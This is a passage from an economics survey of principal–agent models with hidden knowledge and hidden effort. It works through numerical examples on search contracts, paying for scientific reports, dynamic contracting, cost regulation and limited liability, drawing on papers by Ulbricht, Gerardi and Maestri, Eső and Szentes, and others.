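When both the market and the search are hidden, an agent in the strong market can claim that the market is ordinary. He beats the target of 0.72 with probability 0.729 per offer, so he spends 0.137 on average, collects 0.188 and keeps 0.051. The principal can reduce this gain by lowering the ordinary market's target. If she lowers it from 0.72 to 0.68, the gain falls to 0.044, and the surplus in the ordinary market falls by only 0.001. Under Ulbricht's formula, she lowers it to 0.50. In markets where the average offer is worth less than about 0.46, she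 tells the agent to hand over the first offer he gets. The search goes on for as long as it should only in the best market.

Nobody learns anything about the market during the search, so learning is not necessary for this result. In the developer's case, learning meant that cutting the last periods of work lost little surplus. In the search model, one more offer is worth almost exactly its cost near the efficient target, so setting the target slightly lower loses almost no surplus but still reduces the rent.

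### Why a fixed bonus is best

The principal could instead sell the search to the agent, who would pay her 0.718 in the ordinary market and keep whatever he found. That price equals the whole surplus there, so he would break even. But an agent in the strong market who paid the same price would hold out for better offers and gain 0.093, compared with 0.051 under the fixed bonus. The fixed bonus gives him only the saving from finding an acceptable offer sooner, while any pay that rises with value above the target also gives him extra money for finding valuable offers more often.

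Ulbricht proves that a menu of fixed bonuses, each with its own target, is optimal if better markets improve the odds in a regular way and the agent can always pass off a good find as a worse one. A single schedule that pays according to the value of the find always costs the principal more, whereas a shop in a textbook screening problem loses nothing by replacing its menu with a price list. The single schedule would have to rise with value to make agents in different markets stop at different targets, and that rise brings back the extra gain.

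For the same reason, Halac and colleagues' contract keeps the low type's bonus as small as possible, although that bonus may have to vary with the date, whereas the searcher's never has to.

### What house sales can show

Ulbricht cites evidence from housing. Levitt and Syverson (2008) found that estate agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer than homes they sold for clients. Both gaps were wider where the local housing stock was more varied, which makes it harder for an owner to judge a price from earlier sales. Levitt and Syverson took this as evidence that agents' prior information matters. A similar study by Rutherford and colleagues (2005) found a price gap of 4.5%.

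The figures are consistent with agents ending the search for a buyer too early, but an ordinary commission would produce them even without hidden knowledge. On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is about $11,000, of which an agent on a 3% commission would earn about $330 for another week and a half of work. The variation between neighbourhoods is better evidence of hidden knowledge. However, offers may also vary more where houses do, which would make holding out worth more to any seller.

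Commissions also differ from the contract the theory recommends. Ulbricht suggests that the client and the agent often settle the price range first, after which a commission is nearly a fixed bonus. That seems more plausible for rentals and recruitment, where the price or salary is often set in advance, than for house sales, where the seller cares mainly about the price.

### Paying for reports that later prove right

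In both the developer's case and the search, the principal can check what the agent delivers, but a drug company that hires scientists to look for a side effect gets only a report. *A principal–agent model of sequential testing* (Gerardi and Maestri, 2012) studies how to pay for such a report when the truth comes out after the company has acted on it. The company can't see the tests or their results, and the scientists can't pay it anything.

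The numbers from the developer's example fit this model. Suppose the side effect exists with probability 0.8, and each test costs the scientists 0.12. A test detects the side effect with probability 0.2 if it exists and never if it doesn't. The company wants up to three tests, and nobody discounts.

By Gerardi and Maestri's formulas, the cheapest contract pays the scientists 0.834 if they report a side effect and patients later show it, 3.24 if they report nothing after three tests and no side effect appears, and nothing if their report is wrong. The 3.24 payment has to be large because the scientists could skip every test, report a side effect at once and expect 0.8 × 0.834 = 0.668. The contract therefore makes the expected payment for honest testing exceed its cost by exactly 0.668.

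Of this rent, 0.0195 is what a low type earned for three periods of work when the principal knew his ability and could charge no fee. The scientists earn the other 0.648 because the company can't check their results. Both parts depend on hidden effort. If the company could watch the tests, it would pay 0.12 for each, and the scientists would have no reason to lie. Since the rent grows with the number of tests, the company stops testing too early even when the scientists know nothing at the start that the company doesn't.

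Suppose the scientists also have private information about how likely the side effect is, and the company wants the same number of tests either way. An optimistic team puts the chance of finding something to report at 0.9, and a less optimistic team puts it at 0.8. The optimistic team could take the less optimistic team's contract, report a side effect at once and expect a payoff of 0.9 × 0.834 = 0.751. Its own contract must be worth that much, compared with 0.634 if the company knew its belief. The less optimistic team would also be tempted by a contract this generous, so the company has to raise that team's payment for correctly reporting no side effect. Both teams gain from their private information, unlike the low type in Halac and colleagues' model.

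The company offers two contracts only if the teams' beliefs are far enough apart. One failed test lowers the optimistic team's belief from 0.9 to 0.878, and if the other team starts above 0.878, a single contract for both is best. Suppose the other team starts at 0.89. To separate the teams, the company would shift the optimistic team's pay towards reports of a side effect, which would deter the other team if it tested from the beginning. But if the other team skipped the first test, its belief would still be 0.89, higher than that of an optimistic team that had tested and failed, and the shift would attract it. The company can't separate the teams because of the same private learning that complicates the developer's contract here.

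### News that arrives after signing

The scientists earn a rent on results they get after signing because the company can't charge them in advance. Eső and Szentes (2017), in *Dynamic contracting*, show how much a principal can gain from an advance charge. In their model the agent has some private information at signing, learns more as the contract proceeds, and takes hidden actions. He can pay the principal, and both his payoff and her revenue are linear in money.

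The theorem depends on separating what is new in the agent's later information from what he could already predict. In one example, an adviser invests for a client, and his ability each year is a weighted average of last year's ability and a fresh random draw, so only the draw is new. Under the theorem, for any plan of investments and effort that the client can get the adviser to follow, she pays the same on average as if she saw the draws herself. Neither of them knows the draws at signing, so she can charge him for their expected value then, and he earns a rent only on what he knew at the start.

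The client invests less than is efficient to reduce that rent, but the shortfall shrinks over time. Suppose the two weights are equal and the adviser's initial ability is 0.4 out of a possible 0.5. By the formula in the paper, she invests what would be efficient if the adviser's ability were 0.1 lower in the first year, 0.05 lower in the second and 0.025 lower in the third. Initial ability predicts current ability less and less well, so underinvesting in later years does less to reduce the rent.

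Eső and Szentes add two qualifications. If the client could see the news, she could get the adviser to follow some plans that are otherwise impossible. The theorem also determines only the average payment, not how payments are spread over time.

The paper then proves that if the adviser's results are informative enough, the client can get close to any plan that rises with ability while paying the adviser no more than the rent on their initial knowledge. Halac and colleagues' model meets few of the conditions for these proofs.

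| Condition | Needed for | In the developer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs linear in money, and no limit on what the agent can pay | Both results | Met |
| Initial types fill an interval | Both results | Not met, since there are two abilities |
| The agent can hide a small lie about his type by adjusting his effort | Both results | Met only for the high type, who can idle part of the time |
| Later information does not depend on past hidden effort | The result on reaching a plan | Not met, since belief depends on past work |
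| No distribution of results is an average of the others | The result on reaching a plan | Not met, since a 0.2 chance of success is a mixture of 0.3 and 0 |

Gaps between types matter because the proof compares each type with others arbitrarily close to it. Eső and Szentes note that Krähmer and Strausz used a simpler model to show that the theorem can fail when types are separate.

The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the developer, though his case fits its main message. If he follows the plan, he learns nothing that the principal doesn't, and his rent comes entirely from the ability he had at signing. In Li's model the agent does make private findings after signing, and he earns a rent because he can't pay a fee.

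The last row of the table corresponds to the high type imitating the low type. If the agent could vary his effort within a period and the principal could see the resulting chance of success, she could pay the low type 0.12 for each period in which that chance was 0.2. The high type could then gain at most the 0.148 that he saves by imitating the low type over five periods. But the principal sees only successes and failures, and the smallest rent she can achieve is 0.180. She can't design a bet that punishes chances of 0 and 0.3 but rewards a chance of 0.2, because the expected value of any bet on a single success is linear in the chance.

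### When noise costs nothing

Noisy results do no harm in some one-period models. *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) studies a regulator who sees a firm's final cost but not its efficiency or effort. Suppose two firms would have costs of 10 and 11 without effort, and saving an amount e costs a manager e²/2. It is efficient for both to save 1. The regulator could reimburse the less efficient firm's cost of 10 and add 0.5 for its effort, but the more efficient firm could reach 10 without effort and keep the 0.5 as rent. If the regulator raises the less efficient firm's target cost to 10.5, the payment for effort falls to 0.125. She loses 0.125 of surplus on that firm but reduces the other firm's rent by 0.375.

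Hidden effort adds no separate difficulty here, because a firm that must reach a given cost cannot choose its effort. The regulator can treat the cost target as a shop treats the size of a package. If chance events raise or lower the measured cost by amounts that average zero, a risk-neutral firm doesn't mind, and a payment that falls linearly as measured cost rises can provide the same incentives. Guesnerie, Picard and Rey (1989), in *Adverse selection and moral hazard with risk neutral agents*, studied more generally how hidden knowledge and hidden effort combine when agents are risk-neutral.

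The regulator would still gain by seeing effort. She could add it to the observed cost, work out each firm's efficiency and leave neither a rent. The regulated firm resembles the developer in that hiding ability or effort alone does no harm, but hiding both gives the better firm a rent. However, the regulator's noisy measure of cost is as good as an exact one, while the developer's record of successes is not as good as an exact measure.

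### Solving the two problems separately

When the agent is risk-averse, hidden effort is costly even without hidden knowledge. *Disentangling Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (Castro-Pires, Chade and Swinkels, 2024) gives tests for when the two problems can still be analysed separately, an approach it calls decoupling. Chade and Swinkels (2021) had earlier applied decoupling to insurance.

1. For each type, find the cheapest way to induce any given effort while giving the agent a set level of utility.
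2. Treat the resulting costs as the costs in an ordinary screening problem, and solve for each type's effort and utility.
3. Check that no type gains by choosing another's contract and then changing his effort.

When the last step succeeds, the conclusions from the separate theories carry over to the combined problem. In the developer's case, the method fails at the first step because it cannot determine the bonus. When the principal knows that the agent is a low type who can pay, every bonus large enough to keep him working costs her the same. The only reason to choose the smallest one is the high type's temptation to pose as a low type, which the first step ignores.

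In *Who and How?*, Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2025) use mechanisms that specify what each agent should do after a truthful report and after a false one. When agents can choose their actions flexibly, this approach completely describes the contracts that induce honest reports and the intended actions.

### When one contract serves everyone

If agents have no money, the principal may do best by offering them all the same contract. In *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard* (2022), Gottlieb and Moreira allow risk-neutral agents to have any private information about their output and their cost of effort. The best menu is a single contract under a separability condition, which always holds when output can take only two values. If those values are success and failure and the agent makes no payments, every type prefers the larger of two bonuses. The principal would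 have to add guaranteed pay to get anyone to choose the smaller bonus, and the result implies that this never raises her profit.

A longer project has more possible outcomes, which gives the principal another way to separate agents. Liu (2025), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection*, shows how this works when an agent with no money can choose any distribution of output and the better type has lower costs. A contract's power is how steeply pay rises with the effort an output requires, and its range is the set of outputs that earn this full rate. Either one contract with a full range is optimal, or the principal excludes some high outputs from the range of the less efficient agent's contract or some low outputs from that of the more efficient agent's.

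In the optimal menu of contracts, the less efficient agent's contract is at least as steep as the more efficient agent's. If riskier output takes more effort to produce, a single contract is optimal exactly when a principal who knew each agent's type would have given the less efficient agent a contract no steeper than the other's. She would like to pay the more efficient agent at a higher rate, but any such contract that he would choose would also attract the other agent, so she pays both at the same rate. If she would instead have paid the less efficient agent at a higher rate, she can separate the two by paying that rate only up to a cap on output.

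The developer's contracts under limited liability have the same structure. The less able agent gets a higher rate over a narrower range, and the deadline acts as the cap.

Martimort, Poudou and Thomas (2025), in *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability*, study a seller who privately knows his production cost and also makes a hidden effort. Even when effort and production are technically unrelated, the seller's lack of money links the problems of hidden cost and hidden effort. The buyer distorts production less than she would if only the seller's cost were hidden, and she may offer the least efficient sellers identical terms.

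### How private knowledge reaches the agent's payoff

Two of Eső and Szentes' examples, the investment adviser and a buyer who can secretly invest to value a product more, suggest what determines whether combining hidden knowledge with hidden effort does harm. In both, the principal trades too little because of what the agent knew at signing, and the shortfall, measured as a reduction in the agent's type, follows the same formula.

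If the client could see the adviser's effort, her shortfall would disappear. His ability doesn't affect his own cost, so she could reimburse his effort and he would gain nothing by lying about his ability. The seller's shortfall would remain even if she could see every investment the buyer made, because the buyer's initial valuation directly affects what the product is worth to him, and he earns a rent on it whether or not she sees his investment. He already chooses the investment she would want for any given purchase, so her profit is no lower when his investment is hidden.

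The paper's general formula for the agent's rent has two terms. The first measures how his initial knowledge directly changes his payoff. The second, which exists only because effort is hidden, measures how much effort he saves, or has to add, when he hides a lie about that knowledge.

This distinction fits the other models in which the agent is risk neutral and can pay. The developer's ability, the searcher's market and the regulated firm's efficiency affect the agent only through the results the principal pays for, so hidden knowledge does no harm unless effort is hidden too. If developers instead differ in their cost of work, the one with the lower cost earns a rent even when the principal observes his effort, and hiding his effort doesn't change that rent.

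No general theorem covers all of these models, and the distinction is less useful when the agent is poor or risk-averse. Hidden effort can then be costly by itself, as it is for the drug company, and adding hidden knowledge can change the contract in either direction. Whether a model includes learning doesn't determine which group it belongs to.
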